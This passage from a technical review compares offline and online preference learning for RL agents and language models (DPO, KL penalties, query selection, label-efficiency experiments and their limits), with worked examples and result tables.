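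The search over all plausible rewards is also too slow to run exactly in most cases. Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, replace it with a game in which a policy is trained to raise its estimated performance and a model is trained to lower that estimate. Their method keeps a guarantee under trajectory coverage without listing the plausible rewards, and in simulated control tasks it performed about as well as the best existing methods.

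### Fresh responses without fresh labels

Song and colleagues ask why DPO might need more coverage than methods such as PPO, which use the same fixed labels but also have the policy generate new, unlabelled responses.

Suppose a starting model writes responses A and B equally often and never writes C. The labels imply that A should be one and a half times as likely as B. A policy that writes A 60% of the time and B 40% satisfies this, but so does one that writes A 30%, B 20% and C 50%. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between A and B, so it is the same for both policies, and the data does not rule out the second.

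PPO usually includes a penalty on the policy's KL divergence from the starting model, calculated on the policy's own responses. As soon as the policy starts writing C, the penalty becomes very large and training pushes the policy back. DPO is meant to include the same penalty but enforces it only on the labelled responses.

If ε is the reward's average squared error on the starting model's responses, the two guarantees are

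shortfall of DPO ≤ c × C(global) × √ε, and

shortfall of PPO-style training ≤ c × C(local) × √ε.

Global coverage is the worst ratio for any policy, while local coverage is the worst ratio among policies within a certain KL divergence of the starting model. The guarantee based on local coverage also requires the reward model's scores to be bounded, which developers can ensure by clipping them.

Suppose the starting model writes A 50% of the time, B 49% and C 1%. The global ratio is 100. A policy whose KL divergence is at most 0.145 can write C at most about 10% of the time, so the local ratio is only 10. But the theorem's limit on divergence is twice the largest possible score, divided by the strength of the penalty. With a largest score of 1 and a penalty strength of 0.1, the limit is 20. Even a policy that always writes C has a divergence of only 4.6, so both ratios are 100 and the guarantee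 no longer favours the online method.

The difference is clearest when the starting model never writes C. In that case, DPO's ratio is infinite and the other ratio is 2. However, the theorem measures performance after subtracting the KL penalty, so any policy that writes C is infinitely bad by definition. Fresh responses without fresh labels therefore protect the agent from C's unknown reward, but they can't show whether C is a good response.

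Song and colleagues tested the idea by adding a KL penalty to DPO, computed on fresh, unlabelled responses. In a summarization test with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the penalty raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44% to 51% and cut the divergence from 69 to 49, averaged over three runs. The gain required no new labels, so a difference between DPO and an online method isn't by itself evidence that new labels help.

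### Behaviour that the agent never produces

Collecting new labels during training doesn't guarantee that anyone will judge C. If the policy writes C once in 100,000 responses, then 10,000 queries with two responses each have only an 18% chance of including it. Training may lower that chance, because every update that makes A more likely leaves less probability for everything else. Even if C appears once, a noisy label may rank it wrongly. The agent in Driss and colleagues' navigation example had this coverage problem, because it kept labelling drives to the same part of the map.

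The usual remedy is an optimistic rule. In the three-route example, the learner would try C because its reward could be as high as 4. If C turns out to be bad, the labels lower that upper limit and the learner tries another route. Zhu and colleagues describe a simpler rule for online learning, in which the learner asks about the pair whose difference in features the existing labels cover worst. In the four-manoeuvre example, after the first, possibly mistaken, label, the learner would ask again about leaving the road.

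In 2024, Xie and colleagues brought optimism to language models with exploratory preference optimization. It adds a bonus to online DPO that encourages the policy to move beyond responses that the starting model usually writes and that are already labelled. Xie and colleagues prove that the policy approaches the best policy even if the starting model covers the best policy poorly, as long as the problem can be explored efficiently. The bonus helps when a label on one response also provides information about many others. If a prompt had a million possible responses with nothing in common, the agent would still have to try most of them to find the best.

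### Why large rewards are expensive

The factor κ in the guarantee of Zhan and colleagues can be more important than coverage. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if the largest possible difference in reward is r, then

κ = 2 + exp(r) + exp(−r),

and the number of labels in the guarantee grows with κ².

| Largest difference in reward | κ | Labels required, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 1 |
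| 2 | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 150 | about 870 |
| 10 | 22,000 | about 19 million |

Labels on very unequal pairs carry little Fisher information. The guarantee covers the worst case, in which every label is this uninformative, but real data usually include closer pairs. Zhan and colleagues note that earlier guarantees for online learning contain the same factor, so collecting fresh behaviour doesn't automatically remove it.

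Comparing behaviours in small steps can reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose we want to measure a difference of 10 points between a clumsy drive and an excellent one. If we also have four drives in between, each 2 points better than the last, we can measure five differences of 2 and add them up. This takes about a ninetieth of the labels that direct comparison would need for the same precision. An agent that improves gradually produces these intermediate drives as it trains, and each new one can be compared with the best so far. A fixed set of drives covering every level of skill would have the same advantage.

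### Recordings first, exploration afterwards

A developer can use existing recordings and also explore. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives a four-step method that uses a fixed, labelled set to decide where to explore.

1. It uses the recordings and their labels to form a probability distribution over possible rewards, and another over how the environment responds to actions.
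2. It draws a reward and an environment at random from these distributions, calculates the best policy for them, and then does the same with a second draw.
3. It runs both policies in the real environment and asks a rater to compare the two trajectories.
4. It updates the distributions and repeats. At the end, it returns the best policy for the most probable reward and environment.

In the three-route example, the labels leave C's reward very uncertain, so C is the best route in some draws and A in the others. If each is best half the time, half the queries will compare A with C. B is almost never the best route, so the method rarely asks about it. As answers arrive, the same route comes out best in more of the draws, and exploration decreases automatically.

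The method also uses two numbers to account for the rater's competence. The first describes how consistently the rater chooses the trajectory they believe is better, and the second describes how close their beliefs are to the true reward. If the first number is zero, the labels are random and the method ignores them. The developer has to supply or estimate both numbers.

Only the final policy counts in the analysis, so poor behaviour during exploration costs nothing. This suits a simulator or an image generator better than a hospital. Leaving out constants and logarithms, with high probability the final policy falls short of the best by at most

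√(q × S²AH³ / K),

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the length of a trajectory and K the number of online comparisons. The recordings enter through q, which limits the probability that they alone would fail to produce a nearly optimal policy. Agnihotri and colleagues give the formula

q = 2 exp(−N(1 + e)²) + exp(−N(1 − e)³/4),

where N is the number of offline comparisons and e limits the chance that the rater prefers the worse trajectory. If e is 0.1, q is about 0.026 after 20 offline comparisons and 0.0007 after 40. If e is 0.5, q is still about 0.29 after 40, so an unreliable rater makes the recordings much less useful.

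In this formula, neither N nor e measures whether the recordings include the best behaviour. A thousand reliable comparisons of route A with route B would make q almost zero, but they couldn't identify route C as the best. Agnihotri and colleagues say that poor coverage weakens their bound, but the formula doesn't show by how much. The exponential saving can hold only when the recordings contain the actions that a good policy needs. Otherwise, most of the information has to come from the online comparisons.

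Exact updating is rarely feasible, so the practical version refits its estimates twice before each query. Each refit uses a random sample of about 75% of the online labels and 60% of the offline ones, and adds some noise. The two results differ most where the labels leave the reward uncertain, so they can replace the two random draws.

On two small control problems, RiverSwim and MountainCar, this version ended closer to the best policy than an earlier posterior-sampling method that also started from the recordings. Larger fixed datasets and more competent raters both improved the result, in line with the theory. It also beat DPO and a related offline method, but those received no online labels, so the advantage could come from exploring or from having more labels. In image generation, it earned higher rewards than the earlier posterior-sampling method on example prompts, which is weaker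 evidence than a test with fresh human judgements would be.

### Where the guarantees stop

The guarantees of Zhu and colleagues and Agnihotri and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, whereas a neural network usually learns its features during training. Zhu and colleagues extend their error estimate to other kinds of reward, but this adds a term that doesn't shrink as labels accumulate, and they leave open how to remove it. The guarantee of Zhan and colleagues allows neural networks, but it requires two things that ordinary training doesn't ensure: the true reward must be among the candidates, and the program must find the best-fitting candidate and the best cautious policy exactly.

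The theorems also assume that a single reward explains the labels. Suppose labellers prefer behaviour A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 73% of the time. No reward can reproduce this cycle. With equal numbers of each comparison, the Bradley-Terry model gives all three behaviours the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair, even though the data cover them all fully. Labels can also be consistently wrong. If a rater mistakenly believes that route C is dangerous, more labels from that rater make the agent more confident in the same mistake.

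Early in training, the bounds may provide no information. In a problem with 6 states, 2 actions and 20 steps, where each step earns at most 1 point, no policy can fall short of the best by more than 20 points. With constants and logarithms restored, and no help from recordings, Agnihotri and colleagues' bound at 97% confidence drops below 20 only after about 23,000 online comparisons. Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots on far more complicated tasks with 700 labels. The theorems are therefore more useful for deciding which behaviour needs labels than for deciding how many labels to buy.

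## How many labels each way needs when training language models

Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained language models both ways and found that an online scheme that also chose its queries adaptively needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match an offline scheme with 200,000. They project that the saving would grow to a thousandfold with a million labels.

### Four schemes and one simulated labeller

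The researchers started with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, fine-tuned on example responses but not yet on preferences. They drew 202,000 prompts from a collection that Google uses in training, on subjects such as writing, coding, mathematics and summarization. They used 200,000 for training, 1,000 for tuning the methods and 1,000 for the final test. Each labelled prompt received one query, so a scheme that used more labels also used more prompts.

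A reward model simulated the human labeller for every query. It was built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model, and trained on real human choices. For each query, it scored both responses, and the program used the Bradley-Terry model to turn the scores into a probability, then drew the answer at random with that probability. For the final test, the trained model and the starting model answered the same prompts. The win rate is the average probability, according to the same simulated labeller, that the trained model's response would be preferred.

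The four schemes were offline, periodic (an update every 25,600 labels), online (an update every 64), and a second online scheme that selected the pairs for which its reward model's predictions were least certain.

### What a batch of labels changes

After each batch, the online scheme first adjusts the reward model to make the labeller's choices more probable. It then adjusts the language model. Take two responses, A and B, and let p be the reward model's probability that a labeller prefers A. Training pushes the log-probability of A up or down with strength

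p − ½,

and applies the same rule to B, whose probability of winning is 1 − p. If p is 0.8, A gets a push of +0.3 and B a push of −0.3. A second term pulls the language model towards a running average of its own recent versions. Because that average also moves, the term limits how fast the model changes more than how far it can eventually go.

The language model writes 16 responses to each labelled prompt, and the labeller compares two of them, picked at random. The language model trains on that pair and on a second pair, made up of the responses that the reward model scores highest and lowest. It then trains on another 64 prompts that nobody labels, so the labeller has seen only about a quarter of the pairs it trains on.

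### The late collapse and its remedy

Online training of this kind tends to fail after a promising start. The win rate climbs for some number of batches and then drops sharply, which Asghari and colleagues call "tanking". A developer can go back to a version saved before the drop, or delay it with a lower learning rate, but both gave a worse model than the remedy they found. They added a small positive number ε to every push:

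p − ½ + ε.

They call this an "affirmative nudge" and don't publish its size. If ε were 0.05, the pushes in the example would become +0.35 and −0.25.

The paper doesn't explain why this works, but an earlier finding suggests a reason. Without the nudge, the two pushes always add up to zero, so training acts only on the gap between A and B. As with DPO, both responses can then become less likely while the gap widens. Tang and colleagues observed this in 2024 with a related training rule, which lowered the probability of even the preferred responses in the dataset. That probability may shift to responses the reward model hasn't learned to score. With the nudge, the pushes on the two sampled responses have a positive sum, which should keep more of the probability on responses the model actually writes.

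The nudge may also make the model more confident in the responses it already tends to give, because when p is ½, both responses get a push of +ε whatever their quality.

### Fresh responses or better questions

The fourth scheme needs to measure how uncertain its reward estimates are, but training a hundred separate 9-billion-parameter reward models would take far too much compute. Its ensemble instead has 100 members that share one large network and differ only in small networks on top, which add well under 5% to the number of parameters. Each member adds the outputs of two small networks to the main reward estimate. One has random weights that never change, and the other is trained on the labels. The trained network can cancel out the random one on responses like those already labelled, so the members agree on these but disagree on unfamiliar responses, where the random part remains.

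Sixteen responses make 120 pairs, and the program requests a label for the pair on which the members' predicted probabilities vary most. One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking enough water was positive or negative. The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." A random draw can easily produce the first pair, and labeling it would not show which sentiment is right.

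Both online updating and query selection seem to have contributed to the saving. A review in the independent newsletter The Weekly Salt, *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, notes that the periodic and plain online schemes improved on the offline one but didn't match the full method. Asghari and colleagues state the tenfold saving only for the full method, so how much each change contributed remains uncertain.

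Comparing the two online schemes is a fairly clean test of selection, because they generate the same number of candidates and train in nearly the same way. The fourth scheme has a slightly more complex reward model, but the researchers report that this change didn't help the others. The offline and online schemes, however, differ in much more than the age of the responses. Only the online schemes use the nudge, learn from the best and worst of 16 responses, and train on a second set of prompts. Each of these could improve the model without any labels on new behaviour.

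Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, measured the effects of online training and pair selection separately. They trained summarizers with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using a reward model as the labeller. At every size and with each of three training losses, online training on unselected pairs beat offline training, and their own method, SEA, which also selects the pairs, beat both. SEA reached the same win rate as online training on unselected pairs with between a fifth and a half of the queries. If selection saved as much for Asghari and colleagues, online updating and the changes made with it would have to account for a further factor of two to five in their tenfold saving. This is only a rough guess, because the experiments differ so much.

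Some of SEA's saving comes from machine-made labels, because the ensemble labels extra pairs for the language model. On the smallest model, selection helped by itself and the extra pairs helped further. Two competing methods did less well as the models grew. One selected pairs by the gap in the reward that DPO implies, and its clear advantage at 1 billion parameters had almost disappeared at 6.9 billion. The other, Xie and colleagues' optimistic method, exploratory preference optimization, gave a small improvement on the smallest model and none on the larger ones. These results and the negative result in *Random Is Hard to Beat* give reason to doubt that a saving found with one rule or model size will carry over to another.

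Selection also runs out of useful questions if the language model never changes. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), by members of the same DeepMind group, reported large reductions in the number of labels needed while training only the reward model, which then picked the best of a fixed model's responses. When Liu and colleagues rebuilt a version of this method, it stopped improving once the reward model had converged, because the fixed language model couldn't write better responses for the reward model to pick.

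The best rule also depends on who answers the queries. Paid annotators can compare a good response with an odd one, and Liu and colleagues found that such pairs trained the final model faster. People using a chat service want both responses to be good. A rule that always showed two responses likely to be preferred gave the best responses during training, but the model learned more slowly.

### How far the tenfold saving reaches

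The headline comparison doesn't test training in batches, because at 20,000 labels the periodic scheme has not yet had its first update. Until then, it collects the same kind of labels as the offline scheme. With a batch of 2,500 labels, it would have updated eight times. Since shorter periods work better, a developer with 20,000 labels might get much of the benefit of online collection from a few rounds.

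Using one simulator as both labeller and judge is reasonable for measuring how quickly each scheme learns that simulator's preferences, but it can't show whether people would like the result. If the simulator favours long or confident responses, the scheme that learns this fastest gets the highest win rate, much as Ziegler and colleagues' summarizers won by copying sentences. The simulator also suits selection by uncertainty better than real people would, because it makes random mistakes at exactly the rate that the Bradley-Terry model assumes and has a single set of preferences that never changes.

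The thousandfold saving is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted the win rate after n labels with the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b),

where a is the number of labels at which the curve passes 50%, and b determines how fast the remaining shortfall shrinks. If the online method has exponent b₁ and the offline method b₂, the saving at equal win rates grows in proportion to

n^(b₁/b₂ − 1),

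where n counts the online labels. For a saving of 10 at 20,000 labels to become 1,000 at a million, b₁ must be about 2.2 times b₂. The result is sensitive to this ratio. If we keep the tenfold saving at 20,000 labels and make the ratio 10% smaller, the projected saving at a million is about 430. If we make it 10% larger, the saving is about 2,300.

The projection also compares the online method with an offline run on a billion labels, 5,000 times as many as the experiment had prompts for. The curve assumes that both methods will eventually win every comparison. But labels on one fixed model's responses may well stop helping long before that, as the bound of Aouad and colleagues suggests. Then no number of offline labels would match the online method, and there would be no meaningful ratio between the numbers of labels the two methods need.

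The Weekly Salt considers the saving inside the simulator solid but doubts whether the same curve would hold with real annotators, other prompts or stronger starting models. No independent replication seems to have appeared by October 2026. The saving could depend heavily on the mix of prompts. Large differences in reward take many labels to learn, and *Avoiding exp(R) Scaling in RLHF Through Preference-Based Exploration* (2025) identifies questions with objectively correct answers as a difficult case for earlier online algorithms. An average over 1,000 mixed prompts could therefore hide large differences in the saving between mathematics and creative writing.

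### New responses without new labels

Online methods can beat offline ones even when both use the same labels, and Tang and colleagues ran an experiment in 2024 to try to find out why. Asghari and colleagues measured a different advantage. Their offline scheme would count as online in Tang's experiment, because the current model already writes fresh responses when it trains against the reward model.

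In that experiment, labels from an 11-billion-parameter preference model replaced the human labels in four public datasets. The offline policy trained directly on these labels. The online policy trained on new pairs of its own responses, which were labeled by a smaller preference model trained on the same data. Both policies had 770 million parameters and used the same training loss. At equal KL divergence from the starting model, the online policy generally did better, most clearly on summarization and helpfulness. The researchers tuned only the offline version's settings, so a lack of tuning doesn't explain its worse results.

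More varied responses alone couldn't explain online training's advantage over offline training. To test this, the researchers saved every pair of responses from an online run, together with its machine-made label. Training an offline learner on these pairs in their original order would repeat the online run step by step. When they shuffled the order, the offline learner saw the same responses and labels but did little better than one trained on the original dataset, except on a dataset of chatbot comparisons. The model seems to benefit from a comparison mainly when it could plausibly write those responses at that point in training. A little shuffling did no harm, which suggests that responses from slightly earlier in training still work.

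Higher-quality responses didn't close the gap either. An offline policy trained on pairs from the final, highly successful online policy improved only slightly on its starting point. Pairs in which at least one response came from the starting model, or a model close to it, worked much better. This is evidence against replacing online gathering with a fixed set of excellent responses, at least under a loss that contrasts two responses.

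Accuracy at predicting preferences also did not explain why the online policies wrote better responses. When used as classifiers, offline policies agreed with 60 to 70% of the labels in the dataset, while online policies agreed with slightly less than half.

The type of loss made more difference. When the researchers trained the policy to imitate the better response in each pair, the online policy kept most of its lead over the original offline one. But training on the shuffled online data worked about as well as training online, so coverage could explain the gap under this loss. Larger policies, with up to 11 billion parameters, also got more from the shuffled data on two of three tasks, though their advantage from online training shrank only slowly. All the policies were T5 models, which were well behind the best models even in 2024, and the researchers warn that stronger ones might behave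 differently.

### How old the responses may be

If training still works on slightly old responses, a developer can update the model that writes them less often than every step. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied the interval between these updates while training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO. A program checked the answers to mathematics problems, and a fixed reward model picked the best and worst responses to chat prompts. The table shows accuracy on a mathematics test, then scores on two chat benchmarks judged by GPT-4.

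| Update of the model that writes the responses | Mathematics | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, before training | 47.4 | 27.3 | 32.0 |
| Never (offline) | 53.7 | 53.2 | 39.4 |
| Every 100 steps | 58.9 | not reported | not reported |
| Every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 61.1 |
| Every 5 steps | not tested | 78.7 | 58.5 |
| Every step (online) | 58.7 | 83.1 | 62.8 |

Occasional updates gave nearly all of the benefit of fully online training, though not in every test. On mathematics, updating every 100 steps did as well as updating every step, but on chat prompts that interval made training too unstable to use. With GPT-4o as the judge, updating every 10 steps scored 43.0 on Arena-Hard, compared with 50.4 for fully online training.

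These figures concern steps, not labels. The chat training went through the same 1,000 prompts about 47 times, and the reward model could score new responses without more human labels. If people had to judge the responses, each pass would need new labels. The result still supports periodic gathering, because it shows that a model can learn from responses that a slightly older version wrote.

Online training also had side effects. On mathematics, the responses became less varied in every scheme except possibly the offline one. This leaves query selection with less to choose from. The mathematics responses also sometimes became very short and less accurate, which was more likely when the reference model in the DPO loss stayed fixed. On chat prompts, the responses got longer because the reward model scored longer responses higher. Lanchantin and colleagues limited this by choosing the saved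 version of the model with the best length-corrected score.

### A competent start, and what can still go wrong

An untrained car's first attempts are all about equally bad. But a pretrained language model already writes grammatical and mostly relevant responses, some right and some wrong, so the first pairs of responses it produces can differ in ways that people care about.

The reward model also starts with useful features. In the experiment of Asghari and colleagues, it was a copy of the language model with a new output layer, so it could already represent what a response says and only had to learn which features people prefer. A simulated robot's reward network usually has to learn the features from the labels as well. The update rule also gives the language model some protection from an undecided reward model. When the reward model predicts close to 50%, p − ½ is close to zero, so the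 language model barely changes. A robot that maximizes a summed reward doesn't have this protection.

The protection fails when the reward model is confidently wrong. After one batch it has learned from only 64 labels, but the program already uses it to pick the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of 16 responses, where its largest errors are likely to be. If several early winners happened to be long, the language model may start to write longer responses before later labels can show that length wasn't why they won. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* proves that each round of online training can improve the coverage of the next, but only if the batches are large enough.

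A weak starting model can also have the robot's original problem. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models with DPO, either on responses from a public collection or on the model's own responses. The same preference model labelled both sets of responses. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after one round.

| Starting model | Before training | Fixed set of other models' responses | Its own responses |
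|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 8 billion parameters | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 |
| Zephyr, 7 billion | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 |
| Phi-2, 2.7 billion | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 |

Llama-3, the strongest of the three models at the start, gained three times as much from its own responses as from the fixed set. With its own responses, Zephyr gained less than half as much as with the fixed set, and Phi-2 got worse. But once Zephyr had trained on the fixed set, a second round on its own responses raised it to 33.3, compared with 23.8 for a second round on the fixed set. Sun and colleagues infer that a model first needs varied examples and later needs good ones close to its own. The fixed set seems to have helped Zephyr in the same way that demonstrations helped the Atari agents. Part of the benefit may come from imitating stronger models, and the experiment doesn't separate that effect from the effect of variety.

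### What a fair comparison would hold equal

In a comparison of online and offline schemes, the number of labels is the easiest thing to equalize, not counting those a reward model generates. Every scheme should also train its policy on the same prompts, including unlabelled ones, because an offline scheme with 20,000 labels can train on 200,000 prompts if it has them.

Computing is harder to compare. The online schemes of Asghari and colleagues generate 32 responses per label, or 640,000 for 20,000 labels. Their offline scheme generates four per label, two for the labeller and two for practice, or 800,000 for 200,000 labels. The two schemes perform equally well at these label counts, so the saving in labels doesn't require ten times the generation. At 20,000 labels each, however, the online scheme generates eight times as many responses. A fair test at that point would let the offline scheme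 generate as many, for instance by learning from the best and worst of 16 responses. It would also give the offline scheme the nudge if that helped, and give the periodic scheme shorter periods, counting the computing used for retraining.

A comparison of the schemes should assign human labellers to them at random and have other people judge the finished models. It should count the labellers' time as well as their answers, because a pair chosen for its uncertainty may take longer to judge than a random one. Each scheme would also need several runs, since the single runs of Ziegler and colleagues varied so much.
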